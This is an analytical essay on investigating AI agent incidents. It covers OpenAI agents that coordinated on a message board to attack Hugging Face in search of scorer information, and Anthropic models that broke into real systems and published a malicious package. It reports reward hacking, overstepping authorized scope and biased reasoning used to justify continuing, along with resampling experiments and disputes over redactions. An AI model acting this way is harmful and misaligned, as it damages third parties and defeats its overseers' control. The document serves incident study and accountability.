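- **Test the search as well as the dataset.** Try it on items that are known to be there, so that a weak search doesn't pass for missing data.
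- **Sample the smaller channels too.** A nearly complete copy of one message board says little about the others.
- **Check the AI analysis with people and a different model.** Include passages that the first model did not select, and publish how often it was wrong.
- **Look for altered records early.** Compare commands and results with the agent's reasoning, the victim's logs and network records before relying on them.
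- **Label each finding with the data behind it.** Readers need to know whether a claim comes from 30 transcripts or 1,300, and whether a person checked it.

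## Finding out why the system acted as it did

A complete record tells investigators what an agent did. To explain why, they have to answer three questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

- What in the situation prompted the behaviour? Investigators need the prompt, the tools, the permissions and any faults in the task, and ideally a way to change one of these and run the model again.
- What was the model trying to achieve? They need its reasoning and its actions, including what it did when the two came apart.
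- What in training made the behaviour likely? They need training records, earlier versions of the model and, for a firm answer, the means to train another version.

An agent may attack a company because the task it was given is impossible, because it is trying to learn how a scorer works, and because training rewarded similar cheating. All three can be true at once, but each needs a different fix. Repairing one broken task can be quick, but a model that has learned to cheat will meet other broken tasks and may cheat on those too.

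### What in the situation prompted the attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about the situation is the list of tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Nearly all were tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Impossible tasks may have mattered partly because they kept agents running. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those that can't solve it have longer to explore and find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often. To separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a longer run, investigators could take the agents still running after a given number of tokens and compare those with solvable tasks to those with impossible ones.

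Unclear instructions don't explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the prompts told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other route would fail. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope, so its models had more room to misread the task.

When OpenAI tested the models with its products' software and instructions, attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the bare research set-up contributed a great deal to the attacks. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them restrained the models.

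### What the agents wrote about their motives

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers and label every motive they found, so one attacker could have several. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
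| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two labels, so most of the agents wanted both scorer information and answers. The analysis also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was understanding or getting at the scorer for around 60 percent and finding solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another run's records to learn about the scorer.

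That overlap may explain some of the disagreement with OpenAI, which wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online. The emphasis on the scorer fits the rest of the evidence better, because the agents could already generate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The investigators warned that they had not had time to check the labels in detail and that some may be wrong. The 100 agents were also not a random sample. They joined after others had found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, so the table is weak evidence about the agents that had started looking for credentials a day or two earlier.

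The labels can also make an agent's plan look clearer than it was. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no definite idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain new ideas, that it had a large budget left, and that it could help the "broader ecosystem" of agents. Some attackers thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they were supposed to attack, but the investigators could not work out why they thought so.

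Helping peers may have mattered more than the figure of 21 suggests. In other projects on the board, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. One hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but appears to have decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. An agent that mainly wanted to pass its own test would have had little reason to agree, unless it thought it had already failed.

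### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive

A model doesn't always write down what drives its actions, and training can make its written reasoning less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and the agents at Hugging Face made no visible effort to disguise theirs. This makes their reasoning more believable, though it may still be incomplete.

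Reasoning can also seem sincere but be badly wrong. During its attack through PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It could recognize the real internet, but with the earlier context it kept explaining the signs away.

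Investigators can also ask the model. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and collect many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that real systems might be affected. By the time it published the malicious package, almost none did.

However, the wording of the question can change the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers normally and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. In 75 percent of answers, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had no permission. A leading question can prompt an admission like this whether or not it reflects what the model believes.

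Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. One of its tools translates activations into short written descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, 44 had descriptions suggesting that the surroundings were real. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

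None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But investigators who had read only its reasoning would have described an honest mistake and missed how much evidence the model had to dismiss to make it.

### Rerunning the model from a recorded point

Investigators can test an explanation by resampling. They give the model its own transcript up to a chosen action, let it continue, and repeat this many times. The continuations differ because a model's output is partly random. They then change one detail in the transcript, run another set, and compare how often the model takes the action. To avoid repeating an attack on a real company, Anthropic used a Claude model to imitate the replies that outside systems would have sent.

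The table gives the main results from Anthropic's September assessment.

| Model and what Anthropic measured | Change to the transcript | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: acts against the real company's system | None | 69% |
| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Banner saying access is not permitted | 23% |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model: stops within 10 actions | None | 5.5% |
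| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 0% |
| | Neutral sentence added to its reasoning | 14% |
| | Sentence saying the environment is real | 100% |
| Mythos 5: stops its harmful course | No reminder of the task's scope | 0% |
| | Reminder three turns earlier | 40% |
| | Reminder immediately before | 90% |

The Opus 4.7 experiment is the cleanest. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's attack activity, but evidence that the attack was unauthorized sharply reduced it. The model had already identified its target as real, so its mistake was to assume it had permission. With the banner in place, most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data rather than changing anything.

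The neutral sentence raised the internal model's stopping rate from 5.5 to 14 percent, even though it contained no information about the model's surroundings. Any edit can change a model's behavior, so investigators should compare an informative edit with both a neutral edit and the untouched transcript.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns behind most of these rates. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If so, the true rate under the operator's note could be as high as about 6 percent, even though the measured rate was zero.

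A low chance of stopping over a few actions can also add up over a longer run. If the internal model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same reasoning led it to continue at each decision, it might never stop. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

Resampling starts partway through a run, so the model inherits everything it has already done. The fading effect of the scope reminder suggests that this history matters a great deal. After three more turns of its own activity, Mythos 5 ignored the reminder more often than not. To see whether models would act the same way from the beginning, Anthropic built a complete simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In a test of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful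 action in 82 percent. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent.

Those rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and assumed that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. In September, after the reruns, Anthropic concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

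In the most important experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package, and added clues that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent. This suggests that the model's belief that it was in a simulation was not driving the attack, since weakening that belief should then have made attacks less common.

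Mythos 5 would stop if it was certain of reaching real systems, but a strong possibility wasn't enough. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The misconfiguration remains a cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's test environment had been sealed, and this is very likely true. According to the September diagnosis, however, sealing the environment would not have changed the models' behaviour. This diagnosis is easier to believe because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the first one. But Anthropic designed the experiments itself and relied heavily on AI graders to score them. Outsiders can read the published Mythos 5 transcript, but they have no independent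 repeat of the reruns until METR reports.

### Why nobody could do this for Hugging Face

The investigators could not rerun HPIM, the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The most useful experiment would have been to restart agents shortly before they joined the attack and tell some of them that the scorer would check only the flag, not the transcript. If those agents had submitted their flags and stopped, the mistaken belief about the scorer would look like a main cause. If they had attacked anyway, the motives in the transcripts would explain much less than they seem to. The investigators could rerun GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but HPIM might behave differently.

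Anthropic re-created the incident in simplified form with its own models. It gave the agent an impossible hacking task, a package manager with deliberately easy flaws, a simulated Hugging Face, and a message board where other agents had left instructions for the attack. Anthropic tested eight released or production models, and none attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 percent). The impossible task and the message board were therefore not enough to make every model attack, which suggests that training played a part.

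### Looking for causes in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. If the scoring doesn't detect this, training makes the model more likely to do it again.

Investigators can check in two ways whether training led the system to act as it did. To find out whether training rewarded the behaviour, they can search the training records for episodes that resemble the incident, check whether those episodes earned rewards, and measure whether they became more common. To find out whether the suspected episodes made a difference, they can train a second version of the model without them and compare the two. Retraining is expensive, and investigators may need several versions because two training runs can differ by chance.

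OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its tools had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and also earned a reward.

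These examples fit OpenAI's finding that cheating and probing increased during training. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents were supposed to work together through an official tool. Its models had also trained during the weeks when agents could use an unofficial message board in Artifactory, so using one again in July differed little from what they had done before.

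This account is plausible and more candid than most companies have been about their training, but it doesn't establish how much training contributed. The measurements of probing and communication come from one of the training runs behind HPIM, and the probing chart covers only part of that run. A model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it might probe more successfully even if nothing specifically rewarded probing. OpenAI's analysis of the causes doesn't include a model retrained without the suspect episodes.

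No independent investigator has checked the analysis. Outside advisers helped to validate OpenAI's "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say whether these included the findings about training.

Anthropic's search was less conclusive. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for its recent models, and the rates stayed level or fell as training went on. In about one Mythos 5 episode in 4,000, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which could not be solved because of a fault. The surroundings were in fact simulated, but the model may have learned to assume so whenever it was unsure.

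Anthropic also ran something close to a retraining test. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more alignment environments, which are tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that it can't finish. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version of Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

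That experiment identifies something that reduces the behaviour, but it doesn't establish the cause. It does support Anthropic's current view that removing early versions of these environments from Mythos 5's training was a mistake. Anthropic had removed them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. However, the version without them also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so two things changed at once.

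The best controlled evidence linking reward hacking to this kind of attack comes from comparing the ordinary and specially trained versions of Opus 4.8 in the simulated Hugging Face test. The comparison makes OpenAI's explanation more credible, but it can't show that the same thing happened inside HPIM.

### A framework for sorting the causes

Before companies began to share transcripts, researchers had to work backwards from news reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, offered a method for inferring likely technical causes from public accounts, while acknowledging that outsiders seldom know the exact ones. Ezell and colleagues start from the records that companies hold. They borrow from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation, and sort causes into three groups:

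- System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools).
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

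The framework links each of the three groups of factors to the evidence that can help identify it. Evidence of the system's reasoning and actions is relevant to all three. Change logs help identify system factors, and records of a tool's errors or permissions help identify contextual factors. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and its settings.

The January incident at Anthropic is a good test because it involved one agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a long chain of small failures. The agent accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It recognized this and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also found a route to the internet, got into a third party's machine, used a password it found there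 to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information.

| Group | Factor | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| System | Scaffolding | A fault stopped the command for ending the task from working |
| System | Training | An older mix of training tasks, not yet studied in depth |
| Contextual | Task | The target was unreachable, and the prompt set no limits on scope |
| Contextual | Tools and information | The internet was open, though the prompt said it wasn't |
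| Cognitive | Action | The agent assigned the conflicting address |
| Cognitive | Understanding | 87% of its reasoning passages treated the attacks as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility of an unrelated victim |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It never questioned whether it had permission |

A news report would probably have mentioned the open internet and the break-in but not the eight attempts to quit, which suggest an easy fix. When Anthropic gave its internal research model a working way to abandon a task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. A working quit command might well have prevented the January break-in too, although that was a different model and Anthropic hasn't reported the same test on it.

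The framework helps investigators avoid overlooking causes, but they need reruns to determine how much each one mattered. It also has no category for what a model was trying to achieve, so investigators have to analyze motive separately.

It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. It would count messages from other agents as information in each agent's context, which is accurate for one agent but leaves out how the group worked. Investigators of a collective attack would need to add a fourth group of causes, covering who assigned work to whom, how plans spread, and how agents persuaded reluctant others to join.

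## Writing the report: redaction, company review and publication

A company that gives investigators access usually reads their report before anyone else does. OpenAI saw drafts of Wijk and colleagues' report for most of August 2026 and commented on the wording. The investigators decided what to conclude, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information, so it controlled how much of the evidence they could publish.

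### From first draft to publication

| Date in August | What the investigators wrote | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first draft, with questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together | Invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up those questions and run more experiments |
| 7 | A second full draft, with a warning that most of the relevant activity was missing | Measured the gap, then supplied a fuller set of transcripts for August 15 and 16 |
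| After 16 | A revised and much expanded draft | Made redactions and gave feedback on the text |
| 26 | The public report | Published its own report the same day |

The first two rounds of company review made this report stronger, although people tend to see such review as a threat to independence. OpenAI was able to help fill the gaps because it saw unfinished drafts.

The schedule left little time for checking. To chart what agents discussed on the message board, the investigators had an AI model sort the messages at the last minute, and they had no chance to inspect how much context it had received with each one. They also had to abandon a better way of identifying messages meant for a particular agent.

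OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The corrections are clearly useful, because OpenAI's staff knew their own systems far better than three outside investigators did. Changes of emphasis and tone are harder for the public to judge, since it has only the final wording. The investigators' worry about deterring other companies also affected this stage, so readers have the most reason to be cautious about it.

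In the final text, the investigators often attributed a fact to OpenAI when they relied on the company for it. For example, they attributed to OpenAI the statement that it had not seen any agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account. This helps readers distinguish some of what the investigators checked from what OpenAI told them.

The investigators shared their draft with OpenAI, which drew on the investigation when it wrote its own report, but they did not see OpenAI's report in advance. As a result, neither side could explain in its report why the two differed on what had mainly driven the attack. If both sides had exchanged drafts a few days earlier, they could have resolved the difference or at least told readers about it.

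### What OpenAI removed

Most of the redactions marked in the report are small. OpenAI removed some figures about the transcripts, the details of how the investigators adjusted their timings for container resets, and part of one agent's name, which the investigators replaced with "[big]". It also removed some context about how it trained and used HPIM, the internal model behind most of the attack.

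The cut about HPIM is the most important of these. It didn't undermine any of the seven answers, because training was out of scope, but it leaves less information for anyone who wants to study how training led to the behaviour.

OpenAI also restricted quotation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators had to paraphrase or drop at least 70. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets for passages whose meaning they were unsure of. In one paraphrase, the word "Excitement" replaces what an agent wrote when its test of a falsified command worked.

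A paraphrase gives only what the investigators think an agent meant and omits the hesitations and odd phrasing that another reader might interpret differently. Rivals could perhaps learn something about OpenAI's training from raw reasoning, but they probably would not learn much more from a hundred short excerpts than from thirty.

### The redaction summary statement

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions" except where they note it.

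Before the investigators finalized the statement at the top, they and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each cut that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important cut, the investigators would have had to qualify the statement.

Readers can infer from an unqualified statement that people who saw the full text think restoring the missing passages would not much change its conclusions. METR made this useful assurance more credible with the very unfavourable statement that opens its November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

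But the statement depends on the investigators' opinion of what is important, as METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* on its pilot with four AI companies. The companies removed several interesting details that supported key claims. METR neither qualified its statement nor marked those cuts in the text, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call". A sceptical reader might have found some of those details more persuasive than what remained.

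The statement also covers only the investigators' own conclusions. If OpenAI removed a passage about its management that was very important to the public but irrelevant to all seven questions, the investigators could leave the removal unmentioned without saying anything false. The statement doesn't cover changes of tone, passages the investigators left out because they expected OpenAI to cut them, or records OpenAI never supplied. OpenAI separately attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that they weren't.

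A list of what is missing would be more informative. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, gave one in a LessWrong comment about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The public version omitted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but they can consider whether the missing checklist matters to them.

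### What METR asks of companies

On October 14, 2026, METR published its general approach to risk assessment. According to CNA, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, under the same approach, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

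Each of these terms blocks one way a company could influence a report without openly censoring it. Employees are likely to say less with a manager in the room. A company without a veto can still delay a report until few people care about it. If evaluators are not allowed to mention redactions, readers will assume that the report includes all the important evidence.

Companies had wanted tighter control than this. In the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with past negotiations said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

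In the new terms it announced on October 15, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

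Press accounts differ on how METR's terms treat customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists them among the things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. Reuters says METR can't see them at all. If Reuters is right, a redaction statement might not show that any of this material was relevant, because METR would not know.

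### Publication terms compared

The acceleration assessment and the review of Anthropic's section on automated research appeared on November 5. METR wrote both under terms that predate those of October 15. The older terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

| Work, all in 2026 | The company's power over the text | How the company used it | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
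| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, or withdraw silently | Companies removed some supporting details | Whether important information was missing |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact any non-public information | OpenAI cut some details and limited raw reasoning to thirty excerpts | The scope and terms, and whether any important cut was unmarked |
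| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto publication | Anthropic cut nothing | That Anthropic had a veto |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative | That Anthropic had cut it, and what kinds of evidence were missing |
| Review of the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report, November | Redact any non-public information | METR described every cut that was important to its conclusions | Whether any finding depended on a cut |
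| METR's longer-term work inside Anthropic, from October | Require narrow redactions, without a veto | Too early to tell | Its objections to particular redactions |

Anthropic had its strongest formal rights over the October review, but the reviewers had read only the risk report and so had little sensitive material to reveal. For the acceleration assessment, METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic cut far more of the text. The amount of sensitive material evaluators have seen seems a better guide to how much a company will cut than the strength of its formal rights.

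A veto is still worse than a right to redact, because outsiders cannot see when a company uses its veto. The October review proves only that Anthropic did not veto that review. The published record would look the same if a company had blocked two others. The silent exit in METR's pilot had a similar weakness.

In the known cases, Anthropic has let METR publish unfavorable conclusions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So Anthropic's redactions have mostly affected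 whether outsiders can check METR's reasons, not what METR may conclude.

### The November assessment and the missing evidence

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and submitted a full report of roughly 100 pages. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide range around that estimate of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

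METR also said publicly that it had seen no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would seriously slow progress within the next 12 months. This is one of its most important findings, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers who expect a shortage of computing power or data to slow Anthropic down can't see how METR weighed that possibility. METR admitted that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks.

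METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because other experts might have weighed the evidence differently. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

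METR said the public must "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling up safely, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

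The safety reason is serious here, because the assessment was about what makes AI research faster. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in hiding the same facts, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular cut. The safety reason is weaker for incidents, because an account of why an agent ignored its limits is more likely to help other developers prevent the same failure than to help them train a stronger model. Details of an attack could still help criminals.

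An incident report could still lose similar evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. If a company removes all training information from a report, the investigators can state whether training rewarded the behaviour but can't show the evidence for their conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity in September (Cotra, 2026). It makes the broader argument that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can sign off a set of books because other accountants know what the signature means, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards. Cotra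 thinks the field can't develop them if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

Her argument is convincing for questions that experts still dispute, such as how to interpret a model's motives, but it is weaker for simple facts. If METR had seen only a log showing when an OpenAI employee received an alert, most people would reasonably accept METR's word for the time.

### Four possible remedies

#### A second reader with full access

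A company could let another independent expert read the unredacted report and tell the public whether the evidence supports the published version. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discussed the redactions in the public version.

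Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best example of what a second reader can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR corrected a misleading impression without disclosing how Anthropic worked.

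A second reader needs to be told explicitly to judge the redactions. In its updated review of another Anthropic report, METR had access to a private supplement and five passages missing from the public version, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

This remedy also gives readers two opinions instead of one, but still no evidence. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the first team misread the hidden material. If the second reader would catch half of such mistakes and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11 percent, which is better but still leaves plenty of doubt.

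Security concerns would make it harder, but not impossible, to arrange a second reader. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. A second organization would need similar precautions. The second reader's task could be small for the Hugging Face report. Someone could compare the paraphrased reasoning with the originals at OpenAI's offices and publish a sentence on whether the paraphrases were fair.

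#### A sealed report for a regulator

The investigators could give the complete report to a public authority before the company redacts it. This would take little extra work, since METR had already written its 100-page version. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, so later readers could confirm they had the original.

The public would learn nothing new at first, but the investigators and the company would both know that an official might one day compare the two versions. The main weakness is that the state offices that receive incident reports in the US may not have staff who can assess a long technical document. Companies would also want a legal guarantee of secrecy, and California's exemption for the reports that developers must file might not cover a voluntary deposit.

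#### Delayed release

Some secrets lose their value quickly. Details of an attack become safer to publish after a fix, and details of a training method may matter less to rivals after a year. The agreement could set a date for publishing the redacted passages, except any that the company gives a specific reason to withhold.

Delay does less harm to incident reports than to the November assessment. The causes of the Hugging Face attack will still interest engineers in 2027. But people need to know now whether AI research is speeding up, and if the assessment were delayed, governments and investors would make many of the relevant decisions before seeing its evidence.

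#### A neutral judge of redactions

When investigators and a company disagree about a passage, a third person they both trust could read it and decide. At OpenAI, investigators and the company negotiated how to describe the redactions, but OpenAI had the final say on what to redact. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can complain publicly about a cut. This puts pressure on Anthropic but doesn't settle who is right, and readers can't judge a dispute about a passage they haven't seen.

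The judge would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a real trade secret, and neither side should be able to dismiss the judge over a decision. The two sides should agree in advance on the test the judge will apply. A sensible test would be whether publishing a passage would do more harm than leaving the public unable to check a conclusion that depends on it. The judge could also order a compromise, such as publishing a range instead of an exact figure.

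The usual objection to all these remedies is that companies that lose control over publication will show investigators less. This is a real danger while access is voluntary, but Anthropic's October terms are evidence that it isn't inevitable, because the company gave METR more access while weakening its own powers over publication.

Of the four measures, a neutral judge would help the public most, because only a judge could restore redacted evidence at the time of publication. A sealed copy and a second reader are easier to arrange and could start with the next investigation. Delayed release makes the most sense for details of attacks.

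### What a report should state about its own terms

A redaction summary statement is a good start, but investigators could tell readers much more without revealing any secrets. A report should state:

- **The company's powers.** Could it redact, delay or veto the report, and on what grounds? Could it also control how the investigators described those powers?
- **What is missing.** How many passages did the company remove, what kind of information did they contain, and which conclusions depend on them?
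- **What the investigators never saw.** Material that they could not read belongs in a separate list from material that they read and could not publish.
- **Which quotations are verbatim.** If the company limited quotation, the report should give the limit and the number of excerpts in the uncut version.
- **The history of the drafts.** When did the company receive each one, and which changes to findings, emphasis or tone followed from its comments?
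- **What the investigators held back themselves.** They may have good reasons, such as protecting a victim, but readers shouldn't mistake this for the company's decision or for a lack of evidence.
- **Any unresolved dispute.** If the investigators think a redaction was unjustified, they should say so and give the company's reason.
- **Where the full version is.** Readers should know who holds it, who else has read it, and whether any of it will become public later.

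## Standing access for outside evaluators

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received most of their transcripts more than two weeks after arriving at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator, already working inside the company when the incident happened, would have started from a better position.

Part of the advantage is that an embedded evaluator has already signed the confidentiality terms, passed the company's vetting and received a working computer and accounts. The investigators at OpenAI had to learn how the company's systems fitted together while working out how agents had broken into them. Someone who had spent months there would know which logs exist, who maintains them and what an ordinary week of agent activity looks like.

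Agreeing on terms before an incident also prevents a company from tailoring an investigation's scope to particular facts, because nobody knows yet what the facts will be. When OpenAI chose June 26 as the first day the investigators could study, some of its staff already knew that agents had been using message boards since May.

However, a company may offer more just after an incident, when public pressure is greatest. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks and broad access to investigate its four break-ins. Under less pressure, a company might sign a narrow standing agreement and point to it when something goes wrong.

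### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI ran a small pilot of embedded evaluation from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and could talk to some of its technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

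The pilot began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and it overlapped with the first two of the incident investigators' three visits. For part of the summer, METR and Redwood had people on site at OpenAI who could read its code while their colleagues were asking for transcripts. But the pilot was about monitoring, so METR had to negotiate separate terms for the incident. Standing access speeds up an investigation only if the agreement covers incidents.

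### What the companies pledged in September

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators, in a passage that Gyges quotes in full. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. As a precedent, Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees.

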